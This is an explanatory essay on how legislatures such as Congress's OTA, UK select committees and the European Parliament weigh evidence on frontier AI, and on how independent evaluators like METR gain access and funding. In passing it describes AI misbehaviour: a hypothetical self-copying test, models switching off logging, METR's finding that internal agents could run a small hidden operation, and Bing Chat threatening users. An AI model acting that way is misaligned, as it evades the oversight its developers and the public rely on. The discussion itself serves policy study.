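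In December 2024, Casado claimed that the discussion of marginal risk rested on "research questions and hypotheticals", but the serious incidents of 2026 have made that claim out of date. His standard remains influential, but people define marginal risk differently, so two legislators who promise to act on "evidence of marginal risk" may be promising different things. Casado means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, while Bommasani and his co-authors mean any additional risk compared with existing tools such as search engines. If AI doubled the number of successful attacks on hospital computers, Bommasani's group would count that as marginal risk, but Casado might not, because the attacks are an old type of crime.

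Bommasani's group has changed its emphasis. In 2024 he and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. A year later a larger group of 20 argued that law should help produce the evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to publish their safety practices, and collect reports of harm after release. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, who may break a company's terms of service when they try to get around a model's safeguards.

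Casper and colleagues go further and treat a lack of evidence as a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Missing evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. Without process rules, developers decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise firms not to write down dangers that a court might later read about.

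They list 15 process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States had fully adopted one, which was to create a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws.

Two parts of their argument are weaker. They print unlabelled quotations from opponents of tobacco, climate and AI regulation, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations do sound alike, but someone with good reason to doubt a danger would use the same words. The cancer doctor was wrong in 1965 because strong evidence already existed, whereas the evidence in 2024 that AI might cause a catastrophe was much thinner. They also call the harm from registering a few companies by mistake "practically negligible". That is fair for registration,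 but outside assessments and regular reports cost much more, especially for a firm just above the threshold.

Their criticism of the 2024 proposal is harder to dismiss. Five of its 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose, including one who was a vice-president at Meta. The enlarged group's 2025 article does list such ties. By then the two groups agreed on most of what a first law should contain. They still differ over thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues defend these as perhaps the only workable measure until governments can test models well, while Bommasani's group doesn't want legislators to rely on them alone. Andreessen Horowitz would probably oppose many of the duties both groups support, because it would regard them as rules on development.

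### Two senators and one probability

People who agree about the danger can also disagree about a law. Suppose a bill would require outside tests of frontier models before developers use them in-house. (All figures here are invented.) Senators Evans and Flores both believe that there is a 2% chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years, that the bill would halve that chance, and that compliance would cost $2 billion. Evans puts the loss from a disaster at $500 billion and Flores at $100 billion.

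A senator who weighs expected costs should vote for the bill if

chance of disaster × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the rule.

For Evans, the expected loss avoided is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $5 billion, so she votes yes, while for Flores it is $1 billion, so he votes no. Dividing the cost by the share of the risk removed and by the loss gives the chance of disaster at which each senator would change sides.

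| Senator | Loss | Cost of rule | Expected benefit | Vote | Changes vote at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | $500bn | $2bn | $5bn | Yes | 0.8% |
| Flores | $100bn | $2bn | $1bn | No | 4% |
| Flores, if he accepts Evans's loss but expects a dearer rule | $500bn | $8bn | $5bn | No | 3.2% |

In the first two rows, a new study that moves the estimate anywhere between 0.8% and 4% would change neither vote. Even if it nearly doubled the estimate, to 3.9%, Flores would still be right to vote no by his own reckoning.

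Now suppose a laboratory tests whether a model will try to copy itself onto an outside computer. The senators agree that it would do so in the test with a probability of 60% if a disaster is on the way, and 20% if not. If the model tries, the chance of disaster rises to

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 5.8%,

and Flores changes his vote. If it doesn't try, the chance falls only to about 1%, and Evans still votes yes. Too many dangerous models would pass this test for a clean result to reassure her. A better test, which caught 90% of them with the same rate of false alarms, would cut the chance to about 0.25% after a clean result, and she would then vote no.

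Research on the rule itself could also settle the matter. Both senators would vote yes if a study showed that compliance would cost less than $1 billion, and no if it showed a cost above $5 billion.

On the same numbers, Flores has reason to wait for the first test and Evans does not. If the risk and the compliance costs are spread evenly over the ten years, a year's delay saves $0.2 billion in compliance. For Evans, the delay loses $0.5 billion of protection, and the first test can't change her vote, so she gains nothing by waiting for it. For Flores, it loses only $0.1 billion of protection, and the test may change his mind. The better test would be worth a year's wait to both senators.

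Bommasani's group suggests that legislators can agree in advance what they will do if a particular finding appears, even if they disagree about when it will. Evans and Flores could pass a law now that imposes the duty once the model tries to copy itself in the first test, since both would want the duty then. Evans would rather it started immediately, but this law is better for her than none. They would first have to agree on who runs the test and what counts as an attempt.

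### What a test can settle

Part of the $400 billion gap between the senators comes from disagreement about facts, which engineers or economists could narrow. The rest may arise because Evans counts deaths in other countries, while Flores counts only those in his own state. Even the formula contains a judgement, because it treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a modest loss that is certain, and many people would pay extra to avoid the risk of the huge one.

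| Question | What research can do |
|---|---|
| Did the model switch off its logging in 12 of 100 runs? | Settle it, if others can check the logs or repeat the test |
| How often would it do so in ordinary use? | Estimate it, if the test resembles ordinary use |
| How likely is a disaster within ten years? | Narrow the range, with few past cases to check against |
| What would the law cost? | Estimate it beforehand and measure it afterwards |
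| How much risk is acceptable? | Show what each choice involves, but not make the choice |
| Who should have to prove their case? | Show who is better placed to gather the evidence, but not decide who should |

Even the answer to the first question depends on what researchers choose to count. Sarewitz compares environmental disputes with the 2000 US presidential election in Florida. George W. Bush officially won the state by 537 votes, and officials had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no choice or more than one. A recount sponsored by the Miami Herald found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots were valid. Similarly, laboratories might disagree about whether the model tampered with its logging if it paused it for a second and then restored it, so one might report 12 cases of tampering and another 9. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing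 their definition before they run the test.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, because the side that carries it loses. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A software company can usually sell first, and its critics have to show harm afterwards. Legislators who say they are waiting for proof of danger have chosen the software rule for AI, and those who want proof of safety have chosen the medicine rule. Either choice is defensible, but test results can't determine which rule to use.

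Treating such choices as scientific questions also limits who can take part. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* argues that disputes over science often stand in for disputes about capitalism, risk or the role of experts, and that only people with credentials can then join the debate. Sarewitz gives the example of world trade rules, which let a country restrict engineered food only on grounds of scientific risk. In many European countries, most people told pollsters they would refuse such food even if it were safe and cheaper, because they had other objections, including distrust of the companies, that the rules did not accept as grounds for restriction.

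Sarewitz proposes a "quiet period" for deadlocked disputes, during which anyone who makes a scientific claim in public must also state their values and interests. He admits that this may sound frivolous, and a legislature could hardly enforce it outside its own building. But a committee chair could apply part of the idea by asking each witness on an AI bill who pays them and what finding would change their advice. If a witness wants more evidence but can't describe any that would be enough, the committee has little reason to wait for it.

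## What difference do a legislature's own research offices and inquiries make?

A legislature that distrusts its witnesses can hire its own experts. The US Congress did so in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members were voting on anti-missile systems and supersonic airliners, and most of their technical information came from the administration that was seeking the funding. A leading Republican on the House science committee complained, "We are constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies." *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) recounts the office's history, partly from interviews with its former directors and staff.

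### How OTA worked

Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board that governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and chose its director. The equal numbers did not keep OTA neutral at first. Several board members found jobs there for their own aides, and in 1977 a Republican left the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on controlling hiring himself. When a senator threatened to halve the budget, Peterson recalls replying that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation.

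An OTA report began with a request from a committee chairman, which needed the consent of the committee's most senior minority member and then the approval of OTA's board. A small staff team did most of the research and writing, advised by a panel of people who disagreed with each other. The panel for a 1993 report on the cost of developing drugs included activists and drug company officials. Fewer than 200 staff consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. A typical report took 18 to 24 months, cost about half a million dollars, and ended with a list of options but no recommendation. OTA also produced one-page summaries.

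OTA could get information that no think tank could. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, a former head of its energy programme said that when government agencies were reluctant to share technical data, he could ask board members for help, and they could have a standing committee issue a subpoena if necessary. An office with the same backing would be useful for frontier AI because developers hold most of the relevant data.

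### Three reports on missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) first responded in April 1984 with a background paper by a physicist on contract, written without the usual advisory panel. He thought the chance of a successful defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly. That November, Warner (1984) argued in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that OTA's reviews of Reagan's defence plans might have compromised national security. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the office's operations.

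The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was more careful with its second report, in 1985. The Democratic-led House Armed Services Committee and the Republican-led Senate Foreign Relations Committee had both asked for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. OTA reprinted statements by Reagan's officials and articles by their critics in the appendices, but the findings still offered supporters of "Star Wars" little hope. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, a third report concluded in 1988 that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it, largely because nobody could write reliable software for it.

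Keiper writes that the 1988 report gave Democrats arguments for scaling back the programme, while many Republicans resented OTA for its position. He gives no example of a supporter who changed sides after reading any of the three reports. One party used the research strategically and the other attacked OTA itself, even though OTA had followed its full procedure for the later reports. Supporters could also accept the engineering findings and still want the programme, because a defence that stops only some missiles might make an attacker hesitate.

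### Why did neutrality not save it?

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the American political scientist Bruce Bimber used OTA to argue that whether experts take sides depends on whom they work for. Experts in the executive branch serve one president, who has reason to reward analysis that supports his programme. OTA served many committees whose chairmen and senior minority members wanted different things, and any of them could make trouble for it, so its safest strategy was to avoid taking sides. On this theory, scientists in a legislature stay neutral because it helps them survive, whatever their private opinions.

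Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on 29 September 1995. Republicans had won both chambers in the 1994 elections, for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. OTA cost about $20 million a year, around 1% of the congressional budget, so closing it saved little but made the promise look serious. Bimber pointed out that OTA had a less formal role in lawmaking than the other congressional agencies. Committees need the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates for most bills, but they didn't have to wait for an OTA report. OTA worked mainly for committee chairmen, so the many new Republicans barely knew it existed.

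Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) draws the opposite lesson from Bimber's account, arguing that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but no constituency, and that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. The essay quotes the historian Gregory Kunkle, who warned in 1995 that OTA "risks becoming invisible" by dodging controversy. But the Democrats were the party most likely to adopt the office, and they had just lost both chambers. To survive in 1995, a partisan OTA would have had to side with the Republicans years earlier, when they had no prospect of controlling the House.

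Many Republicans denied that OTA was neutral. Some former staff told Keiper that 80 to 90% of their colleagues were Democrats. One said that analysts who disliked an idea "would find all the valid technical reasons it would be hard to do" and overlook the reasons it might work. A bipartisan board cannot easily detect that kind of bias, because every sentence in the report may be accurate.

The dates also make Bimber's theory harder to test than it seems. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, when hostile Republicans first had the votes to close it and did so in nine months. Neutrality may have protected OTA through the 1980s, especially while Republicans held the Senate from 1981 to 1987, but a friendly House majority could have protected it just as well.

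### Who does the work now?

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office still exists in law but has no funding. A 2001 bill to fund it again had 87 cosponsors, almost all Democrats. In 2018 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed reviving OTA, which gave the idea some support on the right. Congress then commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration. The academy recommended strengthening two existing agencies and adding a small office for a congressional science adviser, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up a replacement inside one of those agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), since 2002.

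The other agency is the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers questions from any member and handled about half a million questions a year in the mid-2000s. An employee who had also worked at OTA told Keiper that CRS used to call anything that took two weeks a "major project". CRS has the constituency that OTA lacked because it works quickly and serves junior members, but it has less time for original analysis.

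GAO does the slower work of technology assessment. Sargent, who wrote the CRS history, counts 16 GAO assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) argued that the team would grow only if it earned legislators' trust and committees began to rely on it.

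In April 2025, GAO published an assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI. GAO warned about unsafe systems and weak accountability but could say little definite about the size of these risks, partly because developers do not disclose key technical details. That June, CRS published a comparison of American and foreign approaches to regulating AI while Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws. Anyone in that debate could have used the comparison, but its timing doesn't show that anyone did.

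Interviews give a better idea of how much staff depend on these agencies. In 2022 a former Senate staffer interviewed 26 current and former senior congressional staff about where they look for scientific information. *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024) ranks ten sources by how often they came up and how favourably staff described them.

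| Rank | Source |
|---|---|
| 1 | Party leadership |
| 2 | Committee staff |
| 3 | The internet |
| 4 | Constituents |
| 5 | Colleagues on the staff |
| 6 | Government resources, such as CRS |
| 7 | Industry lobbyists |
| 8 | Academic scientists |
| 9 | Think tanks |
| 10 | Non-governmental organisations |

CRS and GAO were most useful to staff with less than three years in the job. The longest-serving staff relied on colleagues, committee staff and lobbyists they knew. One Republican described the usual order of work: "It wasn't really like, what does the research say?" The first questions were about politics and which members would vote for the bill.

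Kirshenbaum found many of these people through her own contacts and asked them about industrial chemicals, engineered crops and climate change, so the exact order may not hold for AI. Committee staff, who ranked second, also work for Congress, but the majority and the minority each employ their own, which may help explain the ranking. Weiss reported in 1989 that staff value information more when they trust the source and understand its political motives. An adviser who openly works for your side meets both conditions, while a neutral agency has to earn trust from people who may never have met its analysts.

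The ranking probably understates the influence of CRS. If a new assistant writes a memo based on a CRS report on AI, her boss will remember the memo rather than the report.

### What counts as evidence at Westminster

The British Parliament has impartial researchers too, but it is better known for its select committees, small cross-party groups that investigate a subject. A committee announces an inquiry, invites anyone to write in, and questions chosen witnesses in public. Its members usually try to agree on a single report, and the government is expected to reply within about two months. In a typical year, Commons committees hear 2,000 to 3,000 witnesses and receive about four times as many written submissions.

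*The webs of belief around 'evidence' in legislatures* (Geddes, 2020) examines what MPs and officials mean by "evidence". Writing about the study for the University of Edinburgh, Geddes describes a "legalistic framework" at Westminster, where evidence is whatever witnesses submit or say, roughly as in a court. A controlled experiment, a company's opinion and a parent's story are therefore all called evidence. Geddes considers this material crucial to an authoritative report, but he argues that politics and the choice of whom to include shape it as well. In a later project, he suggested separating written submissions, hearings and public consultations so that committees would be clearer about what each contributes.

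*The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) covers research use across the whole institution. MPs' staff told the researchers they wanted "killer facts" to make a point credibly. Rose and Tyler, two members of the team, later wrote that credibility was the most important factor in whether people in Parliament used a piece of research. Parliamentary users' reasons for turning to research included understanding an issue, providing balance, learning from other countries and scoring points against opponents.

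Even Parliament's own researchers find it hard to judge whether a source is credible. UWE Bristol's *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* found that these researchers, who must be impartial, worried about citing academics whose political allegiances they did not know. They also found academic work slow and theoretical, whereas other research organisations could publish in time for a debate. An advocacy group with a well-presented report on AI therefore has an advantage over a university, even in an impartial research office.

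A committee's report carries weight because a range of people sign it. A government official told Meg Russell and Daniel Gover, for a study published in 2017, that ministers see the members as "a bunch of serious people who think about these things" rather than as one maverick MP. This fits the informational theory's prediction that a chamber should pay more attention to a committee whose members disagree.

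### Two committees, opposite advice on an AI law

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It had heard 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. The peers thought that fears of human extinction were exaggerated but that a catastrophe was possible. They defined a catastrophe with figures like those in the government's register of national risks, such as more than 1,000 deaths. They advised against a broad new law because the technology was too new and uncertain, but they wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. They also objected to developers using copyrighted work without permission or payment.

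The government did not pass a broad law, but that is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because ministers had announced a similar policy in March 2023. The government also did not make safety tests mandatory. Copyright gives better evidence of whether the committee had influence, because the committee was asking for something ministers had not already decided to do. The government's reply was vague enough that the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained in May 2024 that the government's record on copyright was inadequate and getting worse.

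Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, began a wider inquiry in 2025. It asked what regulation might be needed to protect human rights as companies develop and use AI (UK Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*). In *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the chair, Alton (2025), wrote that he had quoted warnings about existential threats from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He used these warnings, which are opinions rather than findings, to explain why the inquiry mattered.

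In a transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness complained to the committee that the government had no plans to deal with the current risks set out in "their own International AI Safety Report". British ministers had commissioned that report, so they could not easily dismiss it as campaigners' work. The director of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, also appeared before the committee and criticised the government's outlook as "very optimistic", Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 the committee questioned three regulators and the minister for AI.

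In September 2026 the committee called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The government usually has two months to reply, so its response is due in mid-November. Ministers had earlier promised a much narrower bill, which the witness quoted them as saying was aimed at "tomorrow's models, not today's".

One cross-party committee thought a broad law premature, and two and a half years later another thought it necessary. AI changed a great deal in between, which may fully explain the difference, but the committees also asked different questions. A committee on the digital economy will hear a lot about innovation and copyright, while one on human rights will hear about surveillance and discrimination. Members of both could follow their evidence faithfully and still reach the conclusions their remits made likely.

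### The European Parliament and general-purpose models

The European Parliament has a research service and, since 1987, a panel of members that commissions studies of new technology. The draft AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while Parliament was still working out its position. In June 2023, Parliament voted 499 to 28 for duties on the developers of "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had introduced in 2021.

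The day after the vote, Bommasani and three Stanford colleagues published a study that scored ten developers on how well they already met the duties in Parliament's text. The highest score was 36 out of 48. Negotiators could still use the scores in the autumn, when France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct. The final deal in December kept binding rules.

It is hard to say what Parliament's own researchers contributed. Their briefings summarised each version of the law and outside groups' reactions, which helped 705 members follow negotiations that a small team conducted. The clearest sign of research in Parliament's text is the Stanford term "foundation model", a case of conceptual use, but the final law replaced it with "general-purpose AI model".

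### When in-house advice has changed a decision

OTA had its clearest successes on subjects that did not divide the parties as missile defence did. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found no scientific support for using them to screen employees. Five years later Congress strictly limited their use by employers, and Keiper attributes the law in good part to the report. In 1994 OTA examined a plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers for the Social Security Administration, and concluded that the agency had not thought enough about how to use them. Congress worked from OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars, more than OTA's budget for a decade. GAO had already criticised the plan, so OTA should not get all the credit for the savings.

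These cases resemble the veterans' bills in Zelizer's experiments because few members had a public position to protect and the research answered the question they had to decide. OTA also sometimes persuaded members to drop a bill, which leaves almost no historical record, so a count of laws will miss part of its influence.

On contested subjects, in-house advice usually does no more than give both sides the same facts to use. OTA described risks and benefits so evenly that members on opposite sides could "wave the same report to make their case", according to an essay republished by Bunk. Shared facts are useful because two senators who cite the same test result can debate what to do without first arguing about what happened. But the missile defence reports show that this works only if the losing side still trusts the office after it delivers bad news.

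In-house researchers could still change decisions on the narrower clauses of a frontier AI bill, but they would have to work faster than the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did. At OTA's usual pace, a study that Congress requested in July 2026 would arrive between January and July 2028.

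## Who produces independent evidence on frontier AI, and how independent is it?

Researchers who work for legislatures rarely test AI models themselves. They and the legislators who quote test results in speeches depend on a small group of outside organisations, most of them less than five years old. All of these organisations are more independent than a developer's press office, but some are much more independent than others.

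An organisation's independence depends on who pays for its work, who grants it access to the models, who can delay or edit what it publishes, and where its staff come from and go next. It can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, a body that takes no money from companies may still need their permission to look at anything important.

### The producers

Two governments test frontier models themselves. Britain does so through the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of its science ministry, and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first tests to November 2023. AISI had already published results on particular models, but this report, released in December 2025, was its first public account of overall trends in AI. Both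 bodies can work with security agencies, which helps when a test concerns biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and both have had access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers.

CAISI's legal position has been weak because it has had no statute of its own. A new administration can easily rename or redirect such an office, and the Trump administration renamed this one in June 2025. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* was still proposing that Congress formally authorise it.

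METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, to find out whether developers might lose control of them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts its staff at around 35. METR can give legislators a one-sentence measure of what AI can do and a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. Apollo Research, in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive the people they work for.

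Epoch AI measures trends in computing power, spending and test scores, mostly from public information. It also writes tests, and one of them shows why funding matters. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch withheld some problems from OpenAI as a check, so the score may have been fair, but readers should have known about the arrangement from the start.

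The *International AI Safety Report* contains no new tests. Its experts summarise other people's published work, which makes it the most convenient source for a legislator who wants an overview of the whole subject. The European Union's scientific panel, created by the AI Act, advises the European Commission and can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

University researchers can test downloadable models freely, but with a closed model they usually have the same access as a paying customer, so they can learn little about what a company runs in-house. Developers publish a "system card" with each major release, describing the model's abilities, safety tests and known faults. System cards are not independent, but nearly everyone else relies on them. For example, METR's catalogue of cases of AI agents misbehaving drew partly on system cards and partly on incidents that companies had reported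 to it privately, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

| Producer | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can delay or edit | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, including AISI, and a small European Union contract | Developers, except for downloadable models | The developer, in some projects | Founder from OpenAI and DeepMind |
| AISI | British government | Developers, by agreement | ? | Chief scientist from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
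| CAISI | US government | Developers, by agreement | ? | ? |
| Apollo Research | ? | Developers, for unreleased models | ? | Chief executive from Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | Donors and some paid commissions | Nobody, for most of its data | ? | Several left in 2025 to found an AI company |
| *International AI Safety Report* | British government pays for the secretariat | Nobody, because it uses published work | The writers have the final say | Mostly academics |
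| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The Commission, which can demand access | ? | Experts with no ties to developers |
| University teams | Public grants, foundations, companies | Nobody, for downloadable models | Usually the researchers alone | Many move to industry |
| System cards | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer's employees |

A committee that wants to rely on one of these bodies should put the questions marked "?" to it directly.

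### Access by agreement

METR discloses more about its arrangements than most, so it is the easiest to examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The list includes no report that METR produced on a closed model without the developer's involvement.

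METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went further than any of these. Although no law required it, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used those models. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), describe negotiating an agreement for the project. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small operation of their own without any human knowing, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively looking. It expected this reassurance to weaken within months.

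In the invented senate, Senator Adams wanted to know whether the danger begins before a model goes on sale. Testers who see only public models cannot answer that kind of question. The Frontier Risk Report comes about as close to an answer as anyone has, but it covers only four companies. All four agreed to take part, and a company with something to hide could have declined.

The terms also vary by project. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recommends the Frontier Risk Report to Congress as a model partly because the four companies had no right to approve the final text. A month later, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the post. METR (2026) says that both sides informally understood this review as a check for trade secrets and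 that it changed none of METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

This disclosure is unusually frank, and a legislator who cites the evaluation ought to repeat it. METR had attached the same kind of notice to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers AEF-1, a proposed standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If every contract followed one standard, legislators could know who had approved what without reading the footnotes.

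METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026 shows how access to a company's internal data can reveal what its public reports leave out. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data for about 11 weeks and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A legislator who had read only the company's own account would have underestimated that acceleration.

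Anthropic then removed some of the evidence from METR's report before publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had cut a good deal and that this would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help rivals speed up too. This argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide something could also use it, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is doing so.

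The published numbers came largely from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. METR also reported informal polls in which employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such polls are weak evidence, as METR had argued about a staff survey six months earlier.

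### Do donors or developers shape the results?

Critics often complain that a few philanthropists decide what the field studies. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI, and METR's mission is based on the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI. Donors with other concerns might have funded 35 people to study lost jobs or unfair hiring software. If the best-funded testers all study catastrophes, legislators will see a lot of evidence about catastrophes and may assume that other harms matter less.

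METR's funding has grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work from donors that the conference organiser TED brings together. By August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million in six months. Barnes said her problem was finding good researchers, not money.

METR defends itself by saying that independent funding lets it turn down money from AI companies and choose its own research. Its donors now also include Pew and the Packard Foundation, which work on many subjects besides AI. Its findings don't always suit people who fear AI. For instance, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that donors slant the results, but not to the charge that they slant the choice of subjects. A government that wants more evidence on jobs or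 discrimination would have to pay for it.

The opposite complaint is that industry has too much influence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models and can withdraw it. Staff also move between AI companies and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and developers want to hire evaluators who understand frontier models. Business Standard reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, which suggests how much it has to offer to compete.

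Barnes once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it was willing to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR has since ruled out donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it cannot remove.

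The best reply to this complaint is what METR has published about the companies that give it access. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic report which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A legislator who heard that "an independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic" would have missed the criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which is the more useful part of the review.

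Reviews like this show that METR will criticise a company it depends on, but not what happens before publication, such as which projects a company turned down or which evaluators it never invited. Some relevant facts may also stay private. METR's (2026) account of how it protects confidential information describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to matters including its funding and its relationships with developers. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing. This is sensible security, but it means a committee cannot confirm for itself that the public list of donors and partners is complete.

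Developers' influence is more serious than donors' for a legislator who wants to rely on a particular result, because a developer can affect whether a finding from a current study is published at all, whereas donors can affect what METR studies next.

### How quickly does the evidence age?

The number from METR that legislators are most likely to quote is the "time horizon". METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is

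chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a k of 1 would complete a one-hour task 67% of the time and an eight-hour task 20% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes them much faster. It does not mean that AI can do any two-hour piece of office work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are tidy and self-contained, with results that a computer can mark, and that AI agents do worse on messier work. The people who set the times were also new to each project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee less time.

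| First published | Model | 50% time horizon | Later change or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Raised by 55% in January 2026 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | Range of 75 to 350 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Raised by 11% in January 2026 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Figure after a correction in March 2026 |
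| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Not a robust measurement |

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A sponsor who introduces a bill in January and cites a horizon of two hours should expect the best models to reach 16 hours by the following January. The growth factor depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. METR first found a doubling about every seven months over six years, or a factor of 3.3 per year. After updating its tests, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a factor of about 7 per year. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the horizon rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three and a half months.

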